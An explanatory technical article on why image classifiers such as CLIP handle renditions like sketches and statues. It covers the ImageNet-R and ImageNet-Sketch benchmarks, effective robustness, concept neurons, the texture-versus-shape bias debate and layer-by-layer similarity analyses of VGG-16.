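# Why image classifiers recognise sketches, paintings and statues: the mechanisms behind robustness to renditions

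## The benchmarks, the models and the proposed explanation

A rendition is any depiction of an object other than an ordinary photograph, such as a sketch, painting, cartoon, toy or statue. An image classifier is robust to renditions if it can recognise objects in them as well as in ordinary photographs. People recognise renditions easily, but for a long time image classifiers did not, because engineers trained them on photographs. A network that named a photographed banana correctly would often misname a drawn one. CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in January 2021 and trained on pictures and text from the web, did far better. OpenAI soon proposed that this was because single units inside the network respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. Other researchers have looked for different causes, mainly in the training pictures.

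### Classifiers and ImageNet

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one name from a list. The picture enters the program as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers made of many small units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it. Towards the end the network has turned the picture into an embedding, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the last step is simple. For every class *k* the classifier holds a list of weights *w*ₖ as long as the embedding *z*, and it computes

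score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *z* + *b*ₖ

where *b*ₖ is a constant for the class. The class with the highest score is the answer. During training an algorithm goes through labelled pictures and adjusts the weights in all layers so that the right class scores a little higher each time.

This procedure favours any feature that separates the classes in the training pictures, whether or not a person would call it essential to the object. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sea turtles and tortoises. People photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background alone separates the two classes quite well. The background no longer helps when someone draws a turtle on blank paper.

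The photographs mostly come from ImageNet. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, more than 25,000 workers labelled 14 million images in 22,000 categories for ImageNet. The part used as a benchmark has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures. Accuracy, unless a source states otherwise, is the share of test pictures for which the classifier's first answer is right. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, quote the instruction to ImageNet's annotators, which asked for "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Some renditions were included anyway, many of them in the class "triceratops" because the living animal was never photographed, but nearly all the training pictures are photographs.

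### How CLIP trains and classifies

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn pictures and text into embeddings of the same length. It was trained on hundreds of millions of web images and the text that accompanied them, none of it labelled for the purpose. For each image, it learned to pick out the accompanying text from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets.

The measure of fit between an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v* is their cosine similarity,

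cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For image *i*, training turns the similarities into probabilities over all the snippets in the sample:

*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(cos(*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(*u*ᵢ, *v*ₖ)/τ)

Here τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The algorithm adjusts both encoders to raise the probability of the true pair, both from images to text and from text to images. This moves each picture's embedding towards the embedding of its own text and away from those of other texts.

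Classification then needs no further training, which is why it is called zero-shot. To sort pictures into dogs and cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns both phrases into embeddings. The picture is assigned to the class whose phrase embedding is closer to its own by cosine similarity. In the formula for an ordinary classifier, the phrase embeddings replace the weights *w*ₖ, which an ImageNet network has to learn from labelled photographs. The user can therefore change the list of classes at will, but accuracy depends on how the phrases are worded, and OpenAI acknowledged that finding good ones sometimes took trial and error.

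"Zero-shot" means that CLIP was given no labelled examples of the task. This matters for renditions because the web pictures on which CLIP trained may still have included the objects in the test and the styles in which they are shown.

### Two test sets of renditions

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to match ImageNet's validation set in classes and size, because existing sketch collections covered few classes, seven in one case and 345 in the largest they mention. For each of the 1,000 classes, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the search to black-and-white pictures, and took 100 results. They then deleted by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. Where fewer than 50 pictures remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50. The finished set holds 50,000 images, 50 per class. AlexNet, an early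 network trained on ImageNet photographs, classified 12% of them correctly. That is low, but guessing would have given 0.1%, so some of what the network learned from photographs did carry over to sketches.

ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers more styles but fewer classes, with 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes. The team searched mainly on the photo-sharing site Flickr, pairing class names with words such as "art", "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "painting", "sculpture", "tattoo", "plush object", "toy" and "video game". Paid annotators selected the images that showed the intended class, such as those depicting a lighthouse among the results for "lighthouse cartoon". Graduate students then checked that each remaining picture had one correct label.

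The choice of classes makes the test easier than its styles suggest. The team preferred classes with plenty of renditions, such as strawberries rather than radiators, and avoided classes that only an expert could tell apart in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. By design, mistakes among the remaining 200 classes are glaring. Evaluators also commonly limit the possible answers to those 200 classes, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does. Accuracy on ImageNet-R is therefore best compared with accuracy on photographs of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, misclassified 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions.

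The two test sets also overlap, so doing well on both does not amount to passing two fully independent tests. Hendrycks and colleagues included the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch in ImageNet-R, except for mirrored copies, pitch-black images and the class "pirate ship", which the earlier team had collected incorrectly.

The images in ImageNet-R labelled "sculpture", "toy", "plush object" and "origami" are photographs of solid things, with real light, shadow and depth. These things differ from the ordinary object in material, colour and often proportion. A line drawing changes much more of the image, since shading and surface largely disappear and only contours may remain. A network could well recognise a marble lion and fail on a pencil one, or the reverse. Such a difference would not show in the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, who report a single error rate for the whole set without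 a breakdown by kind of rendition.

### Effective robustness

Better networks tend to score higher on every test, including tests of renditions, so a new model may beat an old one on ImageNet-R simply because it is a better classifier overall. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure to separate robustness from general quality. OpenAI then adopted it for CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

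Taori's group had found that, among networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy on a shifted test set follows predictably from accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The relation is close to a straight line if one first converts each accuracy *p* into its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1 and keeps predictions from running past 100%. Let *A* be a model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs and *S* its accuracy on the shifted set. The fitted line gives a predicted accuracy β(*A*), defined by

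logit β(*A*) = *a* · logit(*A*) + *c*

with *a* and *c* estimated from the ImageNet-trained models. Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

effective robustness = *S* − β(*A*)

A model on the line scores zero, however accurate it is. Taori's group used the term "relative robustness" for any improvement in *S*, whether or not the line predicts it.

OpenAI's main comparison is between a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet in the usual way and the best zero-shot CLIP model of the time. Both reach 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, which makes the comparison easy to interpret. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

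| Test set | Content | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ordinary photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs gathered by ImageNet's procedure | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | renditions, 200 classes | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches, 1,000 classes | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | photographs from unusual angles | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
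| ImageNet-A | photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 failed on them | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

Since *A* is the same for both models, β(*A*) is the same too, and it drops out when one effective robustness is subtracted from the other. On ImageNet-Sketch this gives

(60.2 − β(76.2)) − (25.2 − β(76.2)) = 35.0

so CLIP's effective robustness exceeds that of ResNet-101 by 35 points, wherever exactly the line runs. If ResNet-101 sits on the line, as a typical ImageNet network roughly should, 35 points is CLIP's effective robustness outright. For ImageNet-R the same subtraction gives 51.2 points, with a small reservation: the right *A* there is accuracy on photographs of the 200 classes, and two models that tie on 1,000 classes need not tie exactly on 200. The smaller class list also accounts for the odd fact that CLIP scores higher on renditions than on ImageNet itself.

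These scores date from early 2021. They show the improvement that OpenAI set out to explain, but they don't reflect what current models achieve. Even with this improvement, CLIP misclassified two in five sketches.

CLIP's lead on ObjectNet, which contains only photographs, is larger than its lead on sketches. The ImageNet-A result is weaker evidence, because its makers chose images that a close relative of ResNet-101 had misclassified. Even so, a mechanism that applies only to drawings and statues would leave a good part of CLIP's advantage unexplained. Either the cause also applies to photographs, or there are several causes.

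*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* also reports an experiment in which OpenAI kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and replaced the class-name embeddings with weights fitted to ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4%, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Effective robustness fell by more than these amounts, because a model with higher ImageNet accuracy is predicted to score higher on the shifted test sets too. Averaged over seven such sets, CLIP's advantage in effective robustness over earlier networks almost vanished. The image encoder's units did not change, so part of the measured robustness depends on how the final step uses them.

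OpenAI first interpreted the results in a similar way. In its announcement of CLIP, the company conjectured that ordinary networks "cheat" by fitting themselves to the benchmark, like a student who has prepared only with past years' exam papers, whereas a zero-shot model has no chance to do this. The CLIP paper was more cautious and listed the large and varied training data and the use of natural language as other possible explanations. Its experiments did not separate the possible causes.

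### What OpenAI proposed in 2021

Two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI reported that some units in its image encoder respond to a concept across different kinds of picture. The best-known one responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI called these units multimodal neurons; a plainer name is concept neurons. OpenAI compared them to cells in the human medial temporal lobe (here called concept cells) that respond to one person or thing in many forms.

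OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) suggests in its opening that this finding "may explain CLIP's accuracy in classifying surprising visual renditions of concepts". It later describes the discovery as a clue to "what may be a common mechanism of both synthetic and natural vision systems", namely abstraction.

The claims need different evidence. The claim about accuracy is a causal claim about a single model, and it requires both that concept neurons exist and that the model depends on them to classify renditions. Their existence alone is weak support, because any network that correctly names both drawn and photographed bananas has at least one quantity that responds to bananas in either form, the final score for "banana". A unit that behaves the same way one layer earlier may be a cause of the correct answer or just an early sign of it, and either way, how training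 produced the unit still needs explaining. The claim about a common mechanism adds a comparison with brains, and similar responses in two systems could arise in quite different ways.

"Abstraction" also has two meanings in OpenAI's post. The post applies the word to pictures when it describes the test sets as stretching to "complete abstraction and reconstruction", with sketches, cartoons "and even statues" as examples, and to the network's internal code when it describes the highest layers as dominated by abstractions. It is better to use "visual abstraction" for how much detail a picture leaves out, and "form-independent representation" for an internal code that stays the same whatever form the object takes. Renditions vary in visual abstraction, from a stick figure, which has a lot, to a lifelike wax statue, which has hardly any.

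A network can classify visually abstract pictures correctly without having a form-independent representation. It could have one group of units for photographed dogs and a separate group for drawn dogs, both connected to the answer "dog". Such a network would score well on ImageNet-Sketch, but no part of it before the final score would treat the two kinds of picture alike.

That imaginary network is one reason to consider the rival explanations. A network that relies more on outline than on surface texture should lose less accuracy when a drawing removes the texture. A network may also process photographs and drawings with largely the same layers and features, so that what it learns from one helps it recognise the other without a special unit for the concept. The simplest suggestion is that CLIP trained on the many sketches and paintings on the web, so it had already seen images like those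 in the test sets. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tests this possibility experimentally. A network might also combine what it has learned separately, recognising a sketched zebra after training on photographs of zebras and sketches of other animals. Captions could also explain the robustness, because training pulls the representations of a photograph and a drawing that both come with the word "zebra" towards that of the same text.

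Several of these explanations can be true at once. Training data would explain where the ability comes from, while concept neurons and shared layers would explain how the trained network recognises renditions. For example, sketches in the training data could give rise to concept neurons.

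## Texture and shape as cues

A small patch of an elephant's skin, a zebra's stripes or a keyboard's keys can be enough to identify the object in a photograph. Training on photographs rewards a network for using such textures, just as it rewards using the sea behind a turtle. A network that depends on texture should have trouble with renditions. A line drawing of an elephant leaves out the skin's texture, while a bronze elephant has the texture of bronze, which counts as evidence for other classes. If this is why ordinary classifiers fail, networks that rely more on shape should do better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and CLIP may succeed because it relies more on shape.

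### How much local texture can do

The way a ResNet-50 computes its answer makes it easy for texture to decide the outcome. Shortly before the end, the network holds one list of features *z*ₚ for each of *P* positions in the picture, and the embedding *z* is the average of these lists. The score for class *k* is therefore

score(*k*) = (1/*P*) Σₚ (*w*ₖ · *z*ₚ) + *b*ₖ

Each position adds its own amount to the score, wherever it lies in the picture, so elephant skin at many positions adds up to a high score for "elephant". The network can still use shape under this formula, because in an ordinary ResNet-50 each *z*ₚ depends on a large part of the picture and can carry information about the whole outline.

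Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks called BagNets, ResNet-50s altered so that each position depends only on a small square of the image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gives the scores of three BagNets on ImageNet. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters at every position; AlexNet and the ResNets are examples.) With squares of 9 × 9 pixels, in pictures 224 pixels wide, the network's five best guesses included the right class 70.0% of the time. With squares of 33 × 33 pixels, they did so 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

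Small patches are thus enough to classify most ImageNet images, but an ordinary network can use more of the image. To see whether it does, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and four ImageNet-trained networks the same 160 objects as photographs, as black silhouettes and as outlines traced by an edge-detection program. People and networks recognised nearly all the photographs. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on outlines. However, the team pointed out that, whatever cues the networks use in photographs, they might have failed here because they had never trained on anything resembling a silhouette or an outline. Networks perform badly after any large change in the look of their images.

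### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images with natural-looking surfaces in which shape and texture indicate different categories. They used the 160 objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, and the bottle textures showed many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

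Style transfer then combined the shape of an object with the texture of another picture. This technique changes an image's pixels step by step until the image roughly meets two conditions. A trained network's features must appear in the same places as in the object photograph, which preserves the shape. They must also occur together as often as in the texture picture, regardless of position, which adds the texture. ResNet-50 classified one of the resulting images, a cat with elephant skin, as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%.

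The team made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 in which shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. For the networks, the team translated the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. The measure is

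shape bias = *N*(shape) / (*N*(shape) + *N*(texture))

where *N*(shape) is the number of images for which the answer matches the shape, and *N*(texture) the number for which it matches the texture.

Suppose a network's prediction matches the shape's category for 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture's category for 450 and neither for the remaining 600. Its shape bias is 150/(150 + 450) = 25%, although its predictions matched the shape in only 12.5% of the images. A network with 30 predictions that match the shape, 10 that match the texture and 1,160 that match neither would have a shape bias of 75% while recognising almost nothing. This example is extreme, but Geirhos and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

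People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and click on the texture. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, had a texture bias similar to that of a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, so the bias isn't specific to ImageNet.

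A cue-conflict image is a better stand-in for a statue than for a line drawing, because its texture is misleading rather than missing.

### Training that makes texture less useful

If training on photographs encourages classifiers to use texture, training on different images might discourage it. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. Each image kept its original label, so texture no longer predicted the class. The BagNet with 9 × 9 squares included the correct label in its five guesses for only 10.0% of these images, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them did so for 79.0%. That ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs.

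Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, later tested the same network on renditions. It was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R (40.2% versus 36.2%) and ImageNet-Sketch (30.1% versus 24.1%), but less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (60.2% versus 76.2%). A network trained on both stylized and ordinary photographs was about as accurate on renditions (41.6% and 29.7%) and avoided most of the loss on ImageNet, scoring 74.6%.

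Wang and colleagues left the pictures alone and changed the training goal. At an early layer, where each position depends on a small patch, they attached a side classifier that has to name the object from that position alone. The side classifier learns to do this as well as it can, while the main network learns to classify the whole picture and to make the side classifier fail. With ℓ for the size of a classification error, the main network minimises

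ℓ(whole picture) − (λ/*P*) Σₚ ℓ(patch *p*)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign rewards early features that are useless for naming the object patch by patch, so that the later layers have to combine information from several places.

On ImageNet-Sketch, the penalty raised AlexNet's accuracy only slightly, from 12.0% to 13.1%. The new version correctly classified 1,617 sketches that the old one had missed, but got 1,098 wrong that the old one had got right. Some of the corrected errors fit the theory well. The old network had mistaken a stethoscope for a hook and an Afghan hound for a mop, apparently because part of the drawing looked like a hook or a mop. The gain was larger on PACS, a collection with seven classes in four styles, where accuracy on sketches rose from 54% to 62.6%. There the network had trained on paintings and cartoons as well as photographs, and it had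 far fewer classes to tell apart.

Other remedies produced larger gains with AlexNet. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) proposes passing training pictures through random filters, which disturb texture more than shape. This raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 10.3% to 18.1%, compared with 17.6% for an AlexNet trained with Stylized ImageNet.

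Hendrycks and colleagues compared several kinds of augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures). AugMix chains together simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of tones. Their own method, DeepAugment, passes a photograph through a network built to compress or sharpen images while randomly damaging that network's weights and signals, which produces a distorted but recognisable picture. On ImageNet-R, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 41.1% with AugMix, to 42.2% with DeepAugment and to 46.8% with both. Hendrycks and colleagues took these gains as support for the texture hypothesis. However, ResNet-152, a deeper network, reached 41.3% without special augmentation, about the same as ResNet-50 with AugMix.

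The best combination adds 10.7 points on ImageNet-R, while CLIP's lead over a ResNet-101 was 51.2 points. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that some networks trained on huge collections of pictures from Instagram or elsewhere on the web also beat DeepAugment on ImageNet-R, but it was unclear how many renditions those collections held.

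### Is shape bias the cause?

Even the modest gains from training on Stylized ImageNet may come from exposure to varied styles, with a higher shape bias as a by-product. The dataset removes the usual textures, but it also contains thousands of painting styles, and ImageNet-R includes paintings.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of shape from the effect of painting styles. They turned photographs of 20 ImageNet classes into edge maps, which keep outlines and drop texture, and then made a second version with painting styles applied. Training on the plain edge maps shows what shape contributes, and training on the stylized ones shows what the styles add. According to Gavrikov and Keuper's summary, one form of training increased shape bias without improving robustness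 to common corruptions, such as noise and blur. This is good evidence against a general causal link between shape bias and robustness. It doesn't settle whether shape bias helps with renditions, because a drawing lacks the original texture that a noisy photograph still has underneath.

Gavrikov and Keuper's own study does cover renditions. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet, so that only the training method differed. Seven of them are listed here in order of shape bias, with all figures as percentages.

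| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe from the torchvision library | 17 | 80.3 | 41.6 | 28.4 |
| Original recipe | 21 | 76.2 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
| NoisyMix augmentation | 32 | 77.1 | 45.8 | 31.2 |
| Noisy images | 51 | 67.2 | 36.6 | 20.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 46.8 | 32.6 |
| Strong adversarial training | 72 | 54.5 | 34.8 | 18.6 |
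| Stylized ImageNet only | 81 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 30.1 |

Adversarial training uses photographs with small pixel changes calculated to mislead the network. Its strong form more than tripled shape bias but lowered accuracy on both rendition sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Two networks with shape biases of 51% and 52% differ in accuracy by ten points on ImageNet-R and by more than twelve on ImageNet-Sketch. Compared with the original torchvision training recipe, the newer one lowered shape bias but raised accuracy on both sets.

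The pattern is more regular than these seven rows suggest. Among networks trained without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation between shape bias and average accuracy on three tests of changed appearance: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet. Part of this correlation is built in, because training on Stylized ImageNet teaches the skill that the third test measures. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy was highest at a shape bias of about 50% and lower on either side.

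The evidence for the shape account is somewhat stronger when judged by effective robustness. The network trained only on Stylized ImageNet gained six points on sketches while losing sixteen on ordinary photographs. A loss that large would normally come with lower sketch accuracy, so the gain in effective robustness is more than six points. Removing texture cues from training therefore probably helps with drawings, but a high shape bias does not guarantee an improvement.

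Shape bias explains even less of CLIP's advantage on photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, Gavrikov and Keuper found sizeable improvements only in networks with a strong texture bias. The network trained with the torchvision recipe scored 16.7%, and the one trained on Stylized ImageNet scored 2.4%. CLIP scored 77.1%, and these results provide no evidence that a shift from texture to shape could produce such a score.

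### The dispute over texture bias

These comparisons all assume that the shape-bias score is valid. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test is flawed. Its textures also contain colour and bits of shape. For example, a boat filled with "chair texture" contains recognisable pieces of chair. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives more examples of this. The texture also covers the background, so it occupies more positions than the object does and carries more weight in the score, because the network averages over positions. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

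*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides direct evidence for the objection about the background. Researchers erased the texture outside the object and measured shape bias again. For ordinary networks, this change to the test images raised the score as much as training on stylized images did on the original test. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a control experiment. When they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker, although they considered those images harder to interpret.

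Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. Cutting a photograph into nine squares and shuffling them destroys the overall shape but leaves parts such as a wheel or an ear largely intact. Using 36 squares, each about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks retained.

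| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Removing fine texture from the images reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while breaking up the parts of objects reduced it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

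By the team's measurements, though, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left only about 18% of the shape. A network that loses a fifth of its accuracy when half the texture is removed may therefore still depend considerably on texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue and that shuffling adds artificial edges, which can themselves lower accuracy.

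Part of the disagreement is about how to distinguish texture from local shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Both teams' results fit the view that a basic ResNet-50 relies on detail within small regions and makes little use of how those regions fit together. The network kept 83% of its accuracy on images cut into nine squares and shuffled.

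The distinction between texture and local shape matters more for statues than for drawings. A pencil line changes both the surface of an ear and the look of its edge, so a network that relies on either cue could fail. A marble lion keeps the local shape of the ears and muzzle and loses only the texture of the fur. If Burgert and colleagues are right, older networks should make fewer errors on statues than on drawings. If these networks rely mainly on texture, statues should be about as hard as drawings, or harder. A single error rate for all of ImageNet-R combines statues and drawings, so it can't show which prediction is correct.

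Researchers disagree less about the origin of the bias. The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, yet modern training raised the accuracy retained with 36 shuffled squares from 28% to 62%. Geirhos and colleagues had also changed a ResNet-50's shape bias by changing only its training pictures. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith, traced texture bias primarily to training objectives and augmentations, and less to architecture, according to Burgert and colleagues.

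### Larger models and models trained with language

Earlier studies had found that shape bias tends to rise with the amount of training data, which would fit CLIP's success. In a counterexample from Gavrikov and Keuper, a ResNet-50 also trained on 100 million web pictures performed better in general, but its shape bias was 21%, the same as with the original training recipe.

Training with language may separately affect how models use shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image encoders trained with guidance from text chose shape markedly more often than standard ones on a small cue-conflict set. Burgert and colleagues also cite work in which vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, used shape in a more human-like way. Scores are hard to compare across studies because the test images and calculations differ. For instance, *Adopting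 a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the shape biases for each category, while other studies pool all decisions.

In the removal test, CLIP came closer to people than any other network, within three percentage points on every cue. Burgert and colleagues suggest that this is because learning to match pictures with text favours high-level meaning over low-level visual detail. But DeiT, a transformer (a newer type of network than the ResNets) designed to learn from ImageNet alone, retained 73.0% of its accuracy with the parts broken up, against CLIP's 75.8%. Networks can evidently show much of the human-like pattern without training on captions, which makes matching pictures with text less likely to be the full explanation.

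Burgert and colleagues altered photographs and did not use drawings or statues, so they did not test whether this pattern goes together with accuracy on renditions. The ResNet-50s remain the best comparison, and their shape bias is only weakly related to their accuracy on renditions. None of the seven in the table above correctly classifies half of the sketches or half of ImageNet-R, whether its shape bias is 17% or 81%.

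## Where photographs and drawings part inside a network

When a classifier misnames a drawing of an elephant, the error may arise at any layer. Pencil lines and photographed skin may produce quite different activations (outputs of the units) from the start. Or the early layers may process both pictures in much the same way, and the error may arise only near the end, where the network turns features into a class name. Accuracy and shape bias measure only the final answer, so they can't distinguish these cases. Researchers have therefore compared how networks process photographs and drawings, layer by layer.

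### Comparing patterns of distances

The usual tool, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. It needs pictures of the same objects in two domains, say photographs and drawings. For each photograph, the researcher records the activations in one layer as a list of numbers *a*. The distance between objects *i* and *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − *r*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

where *r* is the Pearson correlation. The distance is 0 if the two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 1 if they are uncorrelated. The distances between all pairs of photographs form one matrix, and the drawings give a second matrix in the same way. The last step is to correlate the two matrices. Spearman's rank correlation is the common choice, and it takes account only of the order of the distances from smallest to largest.

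Three objects are enough for an example. The distances here are invented.

| Pair | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| dog and teapot | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| cat and teapot | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For photographs and drawings alike, the dog and cat are closest and the dog and teapot furthest apart. The ranks are 1, 3, 2 in both columns, so the correlation is 1 even though the distances differ. The sketches have ranks 2, 1, 3. With *n* pairs and a rank difference δ for each pair, Spearman's correlation is

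ρ = 1 − 6 Σδ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

which for photographs and sketches gives 1 − 6(1 + 4 + 1)/(3 × 8) = −0.5.

This analysis never compares a photographed dog with a drawn dog. The activations for the drawings could lie far from those for the photographs, and ρ would still be 1 as long as the distances among the drawings kept the same order as the distances among the photographs. A classifier fitted to the photographs might then misclassify every drawing. High representational similarity means that a layer arranges the objects similarly in both domains, but it does not guarantee that one set of class weights will work for both.

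### A rise and a late fall in VGG-16

Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, applied the method to VGG-16, which had the strongest texture bias of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested. They showed it 42 objects, half natural and half manufactured, each as a photograph without a background, a line drawing and a sketch. A professional artist made the drawings, with contours very similar to those in the photographs, and the sketches, with less detail and distorted contours and proportions. "Sketch" has a narrower meaning here than in ImageNet-Sketch, where most pictures are detailed and closer to what Singer and colleagues call drawings.

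In an online test, 480 people typed a one-word name for each picture. VGG-16 chose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and any breed of dog counted as correct for "dog". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people, VGG-16 and two variants of the network.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 96 | 90 |
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet | 79 | 14 | 2 |
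| VGG-16 trained on Stylized ImageNet | 79 | 50 | 14 |
| VGG-16 with late layers retrained on ImageNet-Sketch | 86 | 79 | 21 |

Each column has 42 pictures, so 14% is six drawings and 2% is one sketch. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between 79% and 14% is far too large to be due to chance.

VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that condenses the result. Three fully connected layers follow, the last of which produces the class scores. Singer and colleagues compared activations in the five pooling layers and the first two fully connected layers. In the raw pixels, photographs had little representational similarity to drawings or sketches. The similarity between photographs and drawings then rose until the fourth pooling layer and dropped sharply afterwards. The similarity between photographs and sketches followed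 the same course but was always lower, and it neared zero in the second fully connected layer. Drawings and sketches stayed similar to each other throughout.

Despite the late fall, the last layers evidently retain information about drawn objects, but in a different format from the one they use for photographs. Singer and colleagues tested whether these layers instead respond to every line drawing in nearly the same way and lose the object. They trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell natural from manufactured objects. A classifier trained on drawings beat chance on other drawings and on sketches, but one trained on photographs did no better than chance on either.

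Human judgements support the same conclusion. The team showed 742 people three objects at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and used the answers to work out how similar people find each pair. Even in the late layers, the network's distances among drawings and among sketches correlated with these human judgements, though less closely than its distances among photographs did.

An untrained VGG-16 with random weights showed the same rise in similarity between photographs and drawings up to the fourth pooling layer, but no fall afterwards. Training on photographs raised the similarity somewhat in the second and third pooling layers and lowered it from the fifth onwards. Singer and colleagues conclude that a network trained on photographs learns to generalise to drawings in its early and middle layers, but that its later layers suppress this ability because they are specialised for photographs.

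The random network supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. It recognises nothing, so its high similarity scores can't be a sign of useful features. The drawings had nearly the same contours as the photographs and the same grey background, and even random filters will preserve some of that resemblance. Much of the similarity in the trained network's middle layers may also come from this resemblance between the images.

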